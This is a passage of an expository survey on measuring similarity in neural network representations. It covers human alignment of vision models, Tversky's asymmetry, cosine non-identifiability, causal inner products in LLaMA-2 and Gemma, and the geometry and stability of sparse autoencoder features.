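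The largest gains were on broad categories. Pictures from different broad categories moved apart, and pictures of the same basic kind moved closer together. In the classifier that had placed lizards near plants and fruits, lizards moved towards other animals. On the sets that took people longest to answer, the retrained networks' three similarities also tended to be nearly equal, which indicates uncertainty. For broad categories, the correlation between this uncertainty and people's response times rose from at most 0.18 to about 0.5.

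Since the retraining used human choices, the higher agreement isn't evidence that ordinary training preserves similarity. If anything, it suggests that it doesn't, because the same networks could represent the broad order much better but hadn't learned to from ordinary training. Retraining also improved accuracy in 32 of 40 comparisons where the networks had to learn new categories from one example each.

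Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, two Google language models trained on pictures as well as text, matched or slightly exceeded the better ordinary vision networks but did clearly worse than the retrained ones. Neither Gemini model is current.

### Is an ellipse as similar to a circle as a circle is to an ellipse?

Cosines, WordNet distances and odd-one-out choices all give symmetric measures of similarity, in which a is as similar to b as b is to a. Tversky (1977), in *Features of Similarity*, argued that human similarity judgments aren't symmetric. People judge the less prominent item to be more similar to the prominent one than the other way round. For example, they say that an ellipse is like a circle, not that a circle is like an ellipse, and they judged North Korea to be more similar to China than China to North Korea.

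Tversky also questioned the triangle inequality, the rule that going from a to c via b is never shorter than going directly. Jamaica is similar to Cuba because of geography, and Cuba was similar to Russia because of politics, but Jamaica and Russia are not similar at all. Angles between vectors must obey the rule. If Jamaica and Cuba have a cosine of 0.8, and so do Cuba and Russia, each angle is about 37 degrees. Jamaica and Russia can then be at most about 74 degrees apart, so their cosine can't be below 0.28.

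In place of distances, Tversky proposed comparing sets of features. If A and B are the features of a and b, the similarity of a to b is

S(a, b) = θ f(A ∩ B) − α f(A − B) − β f(B − A)

The function f measures how prominent a set of features is. The three terms cover the features that a and b share, those that only a has, and those that only b has. If α is larger than β, features that only a has matter more than those that only b has, so the similarity of a to b can differ from the similarity of b to a.

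One reply is that the asymmetry may not belong to the similarity itself. When f simply adds up over features, subtracting the two directions gives

S(a, b) − S(b, a) = (α − β)(f(B) − f(A))

The asymmetry depends only on how prominent each item is, so a symmetric similarity plus one number per item could reproduce it. The psychologist Robert Nosofsky made a similar argument in 1991, attributing many asymmetries to properties of the individual items.

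The length of a vector could serve as the extra number. Suppose each item's vector has a 1 for every feature the item has and a 0 for every feature it lacks. Then (a · b)/|a|² is the share of a's features that b also has, which is a special case of another of Tversky's formulas. If North Korea has four features, China has nine and they share three, the score is 3/4 from North Korea to China and 3/9 from China to North Korea. The cosine is 3/(2 × 3) = 0.5, the geometric mean of the two scores. It is the same in both directions, so it loses the asymmetry that the vectors contain. Using length could work for averages of activations, but not for classifier normals, which have no natural length.

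A symmetric measure can also, in principle, match people's answers when they pick the most similar pair out of three, because that choice has no direction. Keser and colleagues explicitly assume symmetry and follow geometrical models of similarity instead of psychological ones. This simplification is reasonable for ranking dogs, cats and cars, but it means the test doesn't measure asymmetry.

The Jamaica example is harder to answer because the relevant features change with the comparison. *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (2024) points out that the odd-one-out task covers many contexts, since each pair appears with different third objects. Averaging over these contexts gives a stable overall similarity, but a single cosine can't represent both closeness in geography and distance in politics. Muttenthaler and colleagues list the lack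 of context among the limitations of their retrained networks.

### Looking alike and being alike

An image network's similarities can match WordNet's without the network representing meaning, because things of the same kind often look alike. WordNet's animal hierarchy roughly follows biology, and closely related animals tend to share fur, feathers or body shape. Gu and Tresp remark that semantically similar concepts are visually similar, which makes their clusters hard to interpret.

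Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues reply that horses, salmon, eagles, lizards and mushrooms have little in common visually, yet all fall on the same side of the gap. But a network can use visual regularities that people wouldn't mention. Photographs of living things often contain irregular textures, grass or water, while manufactured objects have more straight edges and smooth surfaces.

A later paper from the same group, *A Visual Distance for WordNet* (Pérez-Arnal, Vilalta and colleagues, 2018), treats visual similarity as distinct from similarity in WordNet. It defines the visual similarity of two synsets as the number of unusually active features they share, divided by the number that at least one of them has. The group expected this measure to complement WordNet's distances and did not expect it to produce the same clusters, but left the comparison for future work.

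The most useful cases are those where looks and meaning conflict. In *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do*, Lampinen and Greff (2025) give the example of finding the odd one out among a fox, a starfish and a cat. Most people pick the starfish, but for most vision models it is the cat, because background colour and texture have more influence on the models' similarities. Lampinen and Greff also mention that a system can distinguish hundreds of car models and still fail to capture what a car has in common with an aeroplane.

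*Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* tests this more systematically by deriving the dimensions that best explain a network's odd-one-out choices and comparing them with those behind people's choices. Visual properties clearly dominated the network's dimensions but not the human ones.

Visual likeness also affects human judgments. Many people shown a killer whale, a great white shark and a Siamese cat would probably pick the cat as the odd one out, although WordNet groups the killer whale with the cat because both are mammals. *Does language help generalization in vision models?* (2021) examined word embeddings trained with guidance from various vision models. Embeddings that worked better for classifying pictures also agreed better with human ratings of word similarity, with a correlation of 0.80 across models. The correlation between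 performance at classifying pictures and accuracy on analogies of meaning was −0.08. The paper suggests that people who rate the similarity of two words may partly be judging how similar the things look.

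## Concept directions in language models and the choice of inner product

Muttenthaler and colleagues fitted a matrix to human choices, which changed the cosines between image networks' activations without adding information to the activations. The ordinary cosine is only one way to measure similarity in a latent space, and for language models there is a precise argument that training gives no reason to prefer it.

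A language model turns the text so far, x, into a context vector λ(x). It also has an output vector γ(y) for every token y in its vocabulary, where a token is a word or part of a word. The probability that y comes next is proportional to exp(λ(x) · γ(y)). Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, point out that all these probabilities stay the same if we replace the two kinds of vector by

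Aγ(y) + β and A⁻ᵀλ(x)

for any invertible matrix A and any fixed vector β. The matrices cancel in the product. The vector β adds the same amount to every token's score, which makes no difference once the model scales the probabilities to add up to 1. The training objective depends on the vectors only through these probabilities, so it can't distinguish the two versions.

Such a change keeps parallel offsets parallel but generally alters cosines, as with the stretched gender axis. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory on language models, describes a theorem that fits this contrast. Under certain conditions, linear properties hold either in all models with the same output probabilities or in none.

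### Three cosines for one recommender

Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, worked out how far such a freedom extends in recommender systems. Their data is a table X with a row for each user and a column for each item, such as a film. The model approximates X by XABᵀ, and the rows of B are the item vectors.

One common training objective penalises large entries in the product ABᵀ. Since only the product matters, we can multiply any column of A by a number and divide the same column of B by it. Suppose training on two films gives a product with the rows (0.5, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.5). Someone who has watched only the first film then gets a score of 0.5 for that film and 0.4 for the other. With a suitable A, each of these pairs of item vectors gives exactly those scores:

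| Item vectors, up to length | Cosine |
| --- | --- |
| (1, 1) and (1, −1) | 0 |
| (3, 1) and (3, −1) | 0.80 |
| (9, 1) and (9, −1) | 0.98 |

Steck and colleagues proved that if the vectors have as many entries as there are items, there is always a solution in which the cosine between any two different items is zero. They also simulated 20,000 users and 1,000 items in five clusters, and learned vectors with 50 entries. Three reasonable choices of scale produced very different cosines from the same trained model.

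A second common objective penalises the user vectors and the item vectors separately. Its solution is unique up to rotation, and rotation doesn't change cosines, so the cosines are unique. But Steck and colleagues leave open whether these cosines are the best measure of similarity in meaning.

Their proofs cover only linear matrix factorisation. They expect deep networks to have similar problems or worse, because different layers may have different penalties, but they don't test this. Weight decay, a common penalty on the size of a network's weights, resembles the second objective, so the coordinates of a trained language model are probably not completely arbitrary. *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (2026) argues that the problem comes from objectives that don't constrain angles, not from the cosine itself, and proves that requiring all vectors to have length 1 removes the freedom to rescale.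 This helps with models trained under that requirement, but the formula for a language model's probabilities doesn't include it.

### A different inner product

Park and colleagues propose choosing the inner product based on a principle about concepts. They treat a concept as something that can vary while everything else stays the same, and represent it by pairs of words. For male⇒female, the pairs include man and woman, king and queen, and actor and actress. The concept vector is the average offset between the output vectors of the paired words.

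Two concepts are "causally separable" if they can vary independently. Gender and language are separable because king, queen, roi and reine cover all four combinations. English⇒French and English⇒Russian are not separable, since changing a word into French rules out changing it into Russian. Park and colleagues call an inner product causal if it makes the directions of separable concepts orthogonal.

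To find one, they assume that separable concepts are uncorrelated across the vocabulary. Learning that a randomly chosen token is French should reveal little about whether it refers to a man or a woman. This leads to

⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀ Σ⁻¹ v

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the output vectors, with every token counted once. Using this formula is equivalent to whitening the output vectors and then taking the ordinary inner product.

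The formula removes the arbitrariness described above. If A changes every output vector, Σ becomes AΣAᵀ, and

(Au)ᵀ (AΣAᵀ)⁻¹ (Av) = uᵀ Σ⁻¹ v

The fixed vector β also drops out, because it affects neither offsets nor covariances.

In a small example, king is at (0, 0), queen at (2, 0), roi at (1, 1) and reine at (3, 1). The gender offset is (2, 0) and the language offset is (1, 1), so their ordinary cosine is 0.71. Over these four words, the horizontal variance is 1.25, and the vertical variance and the covariance are both 0.25. The inverse of the covariance matrix Σ has the rows (1, −1) and (−1, 5). Multiplying it by the language offset gives (0, 4). The dot product of (0, 4) with the gender offset is zero, so the two concepts are orthogonal under the new inner product.

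The same calculation gives the directions for changing a concept in the context vector, which are Σ⁻¹ times the offsets:

| | Gender | Language | Ordinary cosine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Output vectors | (2, 0) | (1, 1) | 0.71 |
| Context vectors | (2, −2) | (0, 4) | −0.71 |

Adding (2, −2) to a context vector raises the score of "queen" relative to "king" by 4 and does not change the score of "roi" relative to "king". The ordinary cosine makes gender and language look similar on one side of the model and opposed on the other. Under the causal inner product, each concept has a single direction after whitening, and the cosine between the two concepts is zero on both sides.

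The result depends on the vocabulary. If "reine" is missing, the only French word left is male, so language and gender become correlated. Recomputing Σ from the remaining three words gives a cosine of 0.5. One missing word matters much less in a vocabulary of tens of thousands, but gaps do occur. LLaMA-2, the model in the main experiments, splits "princess" into "prin" and "cess", so it has no output vector for the whole word.

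The principle doesn't determine a unique inner product, which is a more serious limitation for measuring similarity. After whitening, gender and language in the example become (2, 0) and (0, 2), up to a rotation. The offset from king to reine is (2, 2), which has a cosine of 0.71 with gender. Stretching the first axis by 5 keeps gender and language orthogonal but raises that cosine to 0.98. In d dimensions, d such stretch factors can be chosen freely. Park and colleagues say they have no principle for choosing them, and use the simplest option, the formula above. Their argument therefore justifies a cosine of zero between independent concepts much better than any particular cosine between concepts that are partly alike.

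### Twenty-seven concepts in LLaMA-2

Park and colleagues tested the proposal on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, which has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and vectors with 4,096 entries. They used 27 concepts, each with 4 to 63 word pairs. Most of the concepts came from BATS. The others included four language pairs and frequent⇒infrequent, which pairs common words with rarer synonyms.

They first compared each word pair's offset with a concept vector computed from the concept's other pairs. The offsets aligned with their concept vector much better than offsets between random words did, except for the concept thing⇒part (such as bus and seats). This agrees with Fournier and colleagues' finding that offsets in word embeddings share directions to different degrees.

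Most pairs of concepts were nearly orthogonal under the causal inner product. The exceptions formed blocks, including one for verb forms and one for languages. Park and colleagues attribute these blocks to semantic similarity, but a simpler explanation is that concepts within a block often share words or languages. If the average vectors for English, French and German are equally far apart, the offsets English⇒French and French⇒German have a cosine of −0.5, whatever the languages have in common. Two offsets without a shared language, such as English⇒French and German⇒Spanish, are orthogonal if all four averages are equally far apart. Consistent with this, Park and colleagues found that English⇒French had a large inner product in absolute value with French⇒German and French⇒Spanish, but one near zero with German⇒Spanish.

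Word frequency can distort the ordinary cosine between these concepts. In LLaMA-2, frequent⇒infrequent had high ordinary cosines with many concepts that should be separable from it, and the causal inner product made these values much smaller. A likely reason for the high cosines is that the second word of a pair is often the rarer one, as with accept and acceptable, or with an English word and its French translation in a model whose training text was 90 per cent English. Many offsets would then include a shift from common to rare words as well as the intended concept.

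A single dominant dimension can raise the cosine between two unrelated offsets well above zero. Suppose the offsets have about 4,096 dimensions, with independent entries of typical size 1 in every dimension except one, where both have the value 64. That dimension contributes 64² = 4,096 to each squared length, about half the total, so the cosine is about 0.5. If words vary widely along that dimension, multiplying by the inverse covariance reduces its influence.

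The ordinary cosine otherwise worked fairly well in LLaMA-2, where most separable concepts were orthogonal even without the correction. In Gemma-2B, a small Google model from 2024, it failed to capture the meaning of the concepts, while the causal version still worked. Cosines may therefore not mean the same thing in two language models, even if both predict text well.

Park and colleagues also used their vectors to change the model's output. After "Long live the", LLaMA-2's most likely next word was "king". Adding a growing multiple of the male⇒female direction to the context vector made "queen" the most likely word, and eventually pushed "king" out of the top five. In plots for 15 prompts, this direction raised "queen" relative to "king" but barely changed "King" relative to "king", so it affected gender and not capitalisation. These tests support the claim that the directions act on their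 concepts, but they don't show whether concepts with similar meanings have similar directions.

### Animals, birds and mammals

Word pairs can't represent a concept such as "animal", which has no natural opposite. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) extended the method to categories and tested it on WordNet's hierarchy.

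Their vector for "animal" should make animal words more likely without changing the balance between mammals and birds. If it favoured mammals, it would represent a mixture of "animal" and "mammal". Every animal word must therefore have the same inner product with the vector, while all other words have an inner product of zero with it. From this, they prove that after whitening

animal ⊥ (bird − animal)

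This means that the vector for "bird" is the vector for "animal" plus a refinement at right angles to it.

Park and colleagues infer that "bird" and "mammal" should have a substantial cosine, because both contain "animal". This is true if the refinements are also at right angles to one another. Suppose each word's vector is the sum of three components of length 1, which for "dog" are animal, mammal and dog. "Cat" shares the first two components with "dog", "eagle" shares only the first, and "car" shares none. Their cosines with "dog" are then 2/3, 1/3 and 0, similar to the values Fong and Vedaldi obtained by counting shared nodes in WordNet.

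The theorem alone doesn't guarantee that related categories have similar vectors. Let "bird" be (1, 0), "mammal" be (0, 1) and "animal" be (½, ½). The refinement for "bird" (its vector minus the vector for "animal") is (½, −½), which is at right angles to "animal", and so is the refinement for "mammal". Yet "bird" and "mammal" have a cosine of zero. The predicted right angles are therefore not evidence that related categories have similar vectors, and researchers have to measure that similarity separately.

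For that measurement, Park and colleagues used Gemma-2B, which has a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens and represents each in 2,048 dimensions, and later LLaMA-3-8B. They kept the 593 noun and 364 verb categories in WordNet that had at least 50 words in Gemma's vocabulary, counting plurals, verb forms and capitalised versions. The "animal" category, for instance, includes every word below "animal" in the hierarchy. They computed each category's vector with a variant of linear discriminant analysis, chosen so that the category's members would have nearly equal projections onto the vector.

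Park and colleagues computed the vectors from 70 per cent of each category's words and tested them on the other 30 per cent. The theory predicts a score of 1 for members of the category and 0 for other words. Unseen members scored close to 1 and random words close to 0. When they shuffled the output vectors among the words, the scores of unseen members fell to about 0. The words in a real category therefore have something in common that is also found in members left out of the calculation.

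Park and colleagues also compared the cosines between all the noun categories with WordNet path similarity. In Gemma, categories with the same parent had clearly positive cosines. After shuffling, these cosines fell to nearly zero, while those between parents and children remained. Shuffling doesn't change which words belong to which category, so words shared by sibling categories can't explain the difference. This is the most direct evidence in the study that related concepts have similar vectors. But they compared the two sets of values as heat maps instead of computing a rank correlation, so it is unclear how much of WordNet's finer ordering the cosines reproduce.

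Changing the model's context vectors gave the expected results on average. Adding the direction from plant to animal raised the log-odds of animal words against plant words by 5.13 and changed the log-odds between mammals and reptiles by only −0.06. But the change between mammals and reptiles had a standard deviation of 1.22 across word pairs, a factor of more than three in the odds, so many individual pairs still shifted.

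### Right angles for nonsense

Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues, in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, object that this geometry appears almost everywhere after whitening. They made up five categories of about a hundred unrelated words each, including one that contained "toaster", "penguin" and "submarine". In the plots that Park and colleagues had used to illustrate their theorem, these categories looked much like the animal categories. Even replacing Gemma's trained output vectors with random ones gave similar plots.

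Their explanation starts with a model that has at least as many dimensions as tokens. Whitening can make all the tokens in such a model orthogonal, and any invented hierarchy then satisfies the theorem. For example, if three tokens at (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) are put in a made-up category, the category's vector is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). The refinement for the first token is (2/3, −1/3, −1/3), and the inner product of these two vectors is 2/9 − 1/9 − 1/9 = 0, no matter what the tokens mean.

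Real models have far more tokens than dimensions, so whitening can't make every pair orthogonal. But Golechha and colleagues note that random directions in d dimensions have cosines of typical size 1/√d, or about 0.02 in Gemma-2B, so the theorem would still hold approximately. If the whitened word vectors have roughly equal lengths, whitening forces the root mean square of all their cosines to be about 1/√d, whatever the model has learned. So only the pattern of which pairs are above or below that level can carry information about meaning.

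Another weakness of the plots is that the words in them also determine the axes. The average of 100 random vectors in a high-dimensional space contains a hundredth of each one. Each of those vectors therefore has about the same inner product with the average as the average has with itself, while other random vectors have a product near zero. This is enough to make the members of a nonsense category line up. Testing whether a category is real requires words left out of the calculation, as in the 70 per cent test.

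Park conceded in a reply that the original experiments lacked sufficient baselines, and the current version of the paper includes several. One replaces the true parent with a random category and measures the angle between that category and its supposed refinement. The cosine was then far from zero, which Park and colleagues take as a sign that the right angles aren't just a product of high dimensions. But this result would also be expected in high dimensions, because if u and v are orthogonal and equally long, u − v has a cosine of −0.71 with v.

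Shuffling the output vectors is a better control. This preserved the right angles as long as the child's words were a subset of the parent's, as expected from Golechha and colleagues' argument. Park and colleagues then drew a separate 70 per cent sample for every category, so that the child's sample was no longer a subset of the parent's. The true vectors stayed close to orthogonal, while the cosines for the shuffled ones moved to around −0.2.

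Simple averages of random vectors would give nearly that value. For a parent with three times as many words as the child, the expected cosine is −0.19, because the two samples overlap only partly. Real vectors don't show this shift because different samples of animal words give much the same vector for "animal", and the vector for "bird" contains about the right amount of it. The control therefore shows that the results are not entirely trivial, but it is better evidence that words in a category share a component than that right angles are special.

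The two sides also disagreed about opposites. Golechha and colleagues expected joy and sadness to point in opposite directions, so when the two looked orthogonal in a plot, they blamed the method. Park replied that the plot didn't include a separately computed vector for joy. Using the critics' own word lists, Park found a cosine of 0.22 between joy and sadness, about ten times the typical size for random directions. A positive value is consistent with WordNet, since both are emotions.

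*The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models* is an earlier version of the critique. In the discussion under it, the critics called the new shuffling controls much better. They also reported the researchers' argument that joy and sadness are separable because some contexts make both words more likely. The critics were still concerned about using such vectors to steer a model from one emotion to its opposite.

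### Hierarchies from co-occurrence

*Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* offers an explanation for the shared component, if it is real. Nava and Wyart derive it from the observation that words closer together in WordNet occur together more often. They found that a bounded version of PMI falls roughly exponentially with the number of WordNet links between two words. For regular binary trees, they prove that this decay alone makes the leading patterns in the word vectors separate broad branches first and finer ones later. For example, one pattern might separate animals from plants, and the next ones might separate birds from fish and flowers from trees.

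In tests on many small trees of 15 words from WordNet, the leading patterns in both word2vec vectors and Gemma-2B's output vectors matched the predicted patterns much better than those in vectors with shuffled labels did. Vectors built only from the fitted decay also reproduced the approximate right angles that Park and colleagues found between a category and its refinements. The right angles therefore don't require a special mechanism for hierarchies in the model.

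The fitted decay also predicts that the cosine between two words n links apart in the tree of organisms is about e^(−1.235n), if the vectors reproduce the table exactly. This gives 0.29 for bird and animal (one link), 0.08 for the siblings bird and fish (two links), and 0.007 for bird and flower (four links). The order is sensible, but a word is much closer to the name of its category than to the category's other members. Because these values come from co-occurrence, they may also reflect relatedness rather than similarity.

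Nava and Wyart report similar conclusions with and without whitening, but in Park and colleagues' test the right angles disappeared under the ordinary inner product. So the broad pattern of branches seems to depend less on the choice of inner product than the exact angles do.

Other recent work has not settled which geometry to use. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) builds on the causal inner product. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes that the hypothesis is a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations count as the same. Cosines are meaningful only under versions that distinguish a set of vectors from the same set stretched along one direction.

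*Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) discusses the orthogonality account alongside an older result, neural collapse. In the last layer of a classifier, the class vectors can converge to the corners of a simplex, which is a triangle or its equivalent in more dimensions. If all the corners are equally far apart, cosines can't rank the classes by similarity, just as they can't with the orthogonal axes of concept whitening. The paper also cites evidence that some concepts need more than one dimension. A single direction or cosine can't fully represent such a concept.

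The causal inner product is also defined only for the last layer, because its formula relies on that layer's output vectors. Much interpretability research uses directions from intermediate layers, which have no vocabulary of output vectors from which to compute Σ. Park and colleagues call the geometry of those layers an important open question. *The Information Geometry of Softmax* (2026) develops another geometry for the last layer and also leaves the intermediate layers to future research.

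## Analogies among sparse autoencoder features

Many researchers use sparse autoencoders to find directions in a language model's intermediate layers, where the causal inner product isn't defined. This method doesn't require anyone to choose the concepts in advance, so there is no probe dataset or negative set whose faults could affect the cosines.

### Concepts found rather than chosen

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three of them on a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model made by the company Anthropic. An SAE approximates an activation vector x as

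x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

where b is a constant vector, each d is a direction in the dictionary, and each f is a number that is zero or positive. An entry in the dictionary is called a feature. An encoder computes how active feature i is as fᵢ = max(0, eᵢ · x + cᵢ), where eᵢ is a second vector and cᵢ a constant. Training reduces the error of the approximation and also penalises large values of f, which pushes most of them to zero. The three dictionaries had about 1, 4 and 34 million features, of which fewer than 300 were active on an average token. Researchers then read the texts that activate a feature most strongly and give it a name, such as "Golden Gate Bridge".

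Each feature has two vectors. The encoder vector e detects the feature, and the dictionary direction d is what the feature adds to the activation. They differ much as a classifier's normal vector differs from a difference of averages. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) reports that the average cosine between them is about 0.8 in Gemma-2-9B, falling to 0.55 in early layers, and is clearly lower in Llama-3.1-8B. Studies of similarity usually compare the dictionary directions.

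### The search for parallelograms

In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024) searched SAE features for shapes like the one formed by man, woman, king and queen. They used SAEs with about 16,000 features each, trained on Google's Gemma 2 models. They computed the difference between every pair of features, some 134 million per SAE, and grouped similar differences into clusters. If the same offset led from every country to its capital, those differences would form a cluster. Any two differences in a cluster give a parallelogram, or a trapezoid if they are parallel but differ in length.

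The search "found mostly noise", perhaps partly because the dictionary has gaps. *Scaling Monosemanticity* found features for only about 60 per cent of London's boroughs in a dictionary of 34 million features, although the model could list every borough. At that rate, all four words of an analogy would have features only about 13 per cent of the time (0.6⁴), if the gaps are independent.

Another problem is that clustering by direction could group differences by the feature they share instead of the relation they represent. The differences a − b and a − c both contain a, so their cosine can be about 0.5 even when the features are unrelated, as with concept vectors that share a negative set. That is higher than the average of about 0.3 that Fournier and colleagues measured between true offsets for inflections.

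Li and colleagues give a different explanation, which they call distractor features. They examined Gemma-2-2b's ordinary activations, rather than the dictionaries, for pairs of words with a known relation. The activations for Austria, Vienna, Switzerland and Bern were far from forming a parallelogram. In the model's first layer, the offsets between paired words varied most along a direction that corresponded mainly to the difference in length between the two words' last tokens.

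For example, suppose the first coordinate of an offset represents "capital of" and the second represents the change in the number of letters. The offset from Peru to Lima is then (1, 0), and the offset from Switzerland to Bern is (1, −7). Their cosine is 0.14, but without the second coordinate the offsets are identical.

To remove such distractors, Li and colleagues applied linear discriminant analysis to the offsets, using the relations as labels. This method keeps the directions along which the relations differ most, relative to the spread within each relation. After this step, the offsets for each relation formed much tighter clusters, and the countries and capitals came much closer to forming a parallelogram.

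The evidence for this improvement is a set of plots and a score for how well the clusters separate, which was better in the middle layers. Li and colleagues don't report a rate of correct analogies or a count of parallelograms before and after the projection. The improvement was also in ordinary word activations, not SAE features. In 2024 they wrote that the quality of the parallelograms "improves greatly" with the projection, but in the conclusion of the 2025 journal version they wrote only that parallelograms and trapezoids "may be revealed".

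### What a fitted projection gives for free

Linear discriminant analysis can produce tight clusters even when the offsets have nothing in common. Take four offsets at right angles to one another:

(1, 0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 0, 1)

If we label the first two offsets "capital of" and the last two "past tense of", projecting onto (1, 1, −1, −1) gives 1, 1, −1 and −1, so the offsets within each relation now agree perfectly. But if we label the first and third "capital of" instead, projecting onto (1, −1, 1, −1) produces the same perfect agreement.

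The projection can fit any labels perfectly as long as the offsets are linearly independent, which requires no more offsets than dimensions. Gemma-2-2b's layers have 2,304 dimensions, so ten relations with 200 word pairs each, or 2,000 offsets, would be within that limit. With more offsets than dimensions, the fit is no longer perfect, but the projection still makes the clusters look tighter than they would be for new words.

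Reducing the number of dimensions can also force a parallelogram. *Exact semantic readout from compressed vector representations* (2026) considers four people who differ in whether they are writers and whether they are published. Their four vectors must form a parallelogram if they have the fewest dimensions from which both attributes can be read exactly, but need not if they have more. Trained embeddings are inexact, so the paper attributes their analogies to co-occurrence. Still, a neat parallelogram in a two-dimensional plot is weak evidence if someone chose the axes to show the two attributes.

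Fitting the projection to some countries and testing it on others would show how much of the improvement is real. Refitting it with shuffled relation labels would show how tight the clusters become by chance. Pairing countries with the wrong capitals, as Fournier and colleagues did, would also help. Li and colleagues report none of these controls for the projection.

A projection not fitted to the analogies avoids most of these concerns. In *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025) built one from the weights of Llama-2-7b's attention heads, the components that carry information from one position in the text to another. Earlier work had identified some heads that copy a word's meaning and others that copy its exact spelling. Feucht and colleagues summed the weight matrices of the top 80 meaning heads and applied the result to the activations for each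 word.

In the resulting space, Athens minus Greece plus China gave Beijing. Accuracy was 80 per cent, up from 47 per cent with the raw activations. The spelling heads worked better for changes such as code to coding. Keeping only 256 of the 4,096 dimensions didn't reduce accuracy, so the useful information occupies a small part of the space. This supports Li and colleagues' idea that irrelevant information hides the parallelograms.

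The scores aren't comparable with those from 2013 because Feucht and colleagues made the task easier by searching only the words in each task, not a whole vocabulary, but harder by allowing question words as answers. The targeted heads did no better than the sum of all heads on adverbs, comparatives and superlatives. The activations again belong to words chosen in advance, so parallelograms among SAE features remain to be shown.

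### The neighbours of the Golden Gate Bridge

The evidence on whether nearby features have related meanings is more encouraging. Templeton and colleagues examined the neighbourhoods of three features, using cosine similarity to measure closeness. Features for Alcatraz and the Presidio, both in San Francisco, were close to "Golden Gate Bridge". Features for Lake Tahoe and Yosemite were further away, and those for tourist destinations such as the Isle of Skye were further still. The neighbourhood around "immunology" contained groups of features for weakened immune systems, particular diseases and vaccines, with legal immunity well apart from the rest. The neighbourhood around "inner conflict" had regions for trade-offs, opposing principles and guilt.

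They concluded that distance "maps roughly onto relatedness in concept space". In its summary for a general audience, Anthropic goes a little further and claims that the organisation corresponds "at least somewhat" to human notions of similarity. But the neighbours it lists for the bridge include the Golden State Warriors, the governor of California and the film *Vertigo*. A basketball team is related to a bridge in the same city, but not similar to it. If distance reflected similarity, the nearest features should be other suspension bridges.

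Templeton and colleagues also didn't judge the maps systematically. They chose three features out of millions and inspected the maps themselves, without a score, a reference similarity or a comparison with randomly chosen features. They judged the neighbours by their names, which are based on each feature's strongest activations. *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that when the Golden Gate Bridge feature is active, the text usually isn't about the bridge. Templeton and colleagues had themselves found that weak activations fit the names less well and include responses to other landmarks.

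Li and colleagues ran a more systematic test. They recorded which features of a Gemma-2-2b dictionary were active in the same blocks of 256 tokens, across 50,000 documents. They grouped the features by this co-occurrence, without using the vectors, and separately by the cosine similarity of their vectors. Agreement between the two groupings was 954 standard deviations higher than with shuffled labels. A classifier also predicted a feature's co-occurrence group from its vector, with an accuracy 74 standard deviations above that for random vectors.

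Those figures rule out chance, but they don't measure how strong the agreement is. The groups were also very broad, with one containing features for code and mathematics and another covering ordinary English. Because the test used co-occurrence as its standard, its results are evidence of relatedness, as are the bridge's neighbours.

Co-occurrence may even be the cause. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, trained small autoencoders on lists showing which of 10,000 words appear in a Wikipedia passage, so the true features were known to be the words. Each autoencoder compressed a list to a few hundred numbers and then reconstructed it. With 200 numbers, the words' vectors formed clusters such as verbs, names and sports. The clusters were weaker with 800 numbers but returned when training included weight decay.

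Prieto and colleagues attribute this to what they call constructive interference. If "December" and "Christmas" have similar vectors, one helps to reconstruct the other, which saves space when the two often occur together. The words and texts were the same in every run, so the similarity of two vectors depends on how much the network has to compress as well as on which words occur together.

### Splitting and instability

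A feature's neighbours also depend on the dictionary's size. *Scaling Monosemanticity* describes a "San Francisco" feature in the smallest dictionary that splits into two features in the next and eleven in the largest, all close to the original. In the small dictionary, its nearest neighbours might be other cities. In the large one, each of the eleven could have the other ten as its nearest neighbours, even though both dictionaries were trained on the same model. Splitting also complicates analogies, because a dictionary may contain several "king" features and it is unclear which one to use in the parallelogram.

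The features an SAE learns also depend on its random starting values. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in these values. They counted a feature as shared if each of its two vectors had a cosine of at least 0.7 with the corresponding vector of its match in the other dictionary. Only 42 per cent of features were shared for Pythia 160M, a small language model, and 30 per cent for Llama 3 8B with a larger dictionary. Many of the unmatched features were easy to interpret. An older type of SAE was more stable, but larger dictionaries overlapped less, so adding features to fill gaps makes this problem worse.

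Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75 per cent of the other dictionaries. This figure is probably higher partly because their dictionaries were smaller and their matching rule was looser, comparing only the dictionary directions. Most features reappeared in either nearly all of the other dictionaries or almost none. The unstable features tended to respond to fragments of words or punctuation, and removing them had little effect on the model's predictions.

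The unstable features together span much the same subspace in each run, which suggests that different runs divide the same region differently. Suppose one run finds features at (1, 0) and (0, 1) in a plane, and another finds them at (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). Both pairs span the plane, but their cosines with a stable feature at (1, 0) are 1 and 0 in the first run and 0.71 and −0.71 in the second.

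Gerasimov and colleagues built dictionaries mostly from stable features without losing reconstruction accuracy, and such dictionaries are a better starting point for measuring similarity. But a feature counts as "reappearing" at a cosine of 0.7, so its direction can still differ by about 45 degrees.

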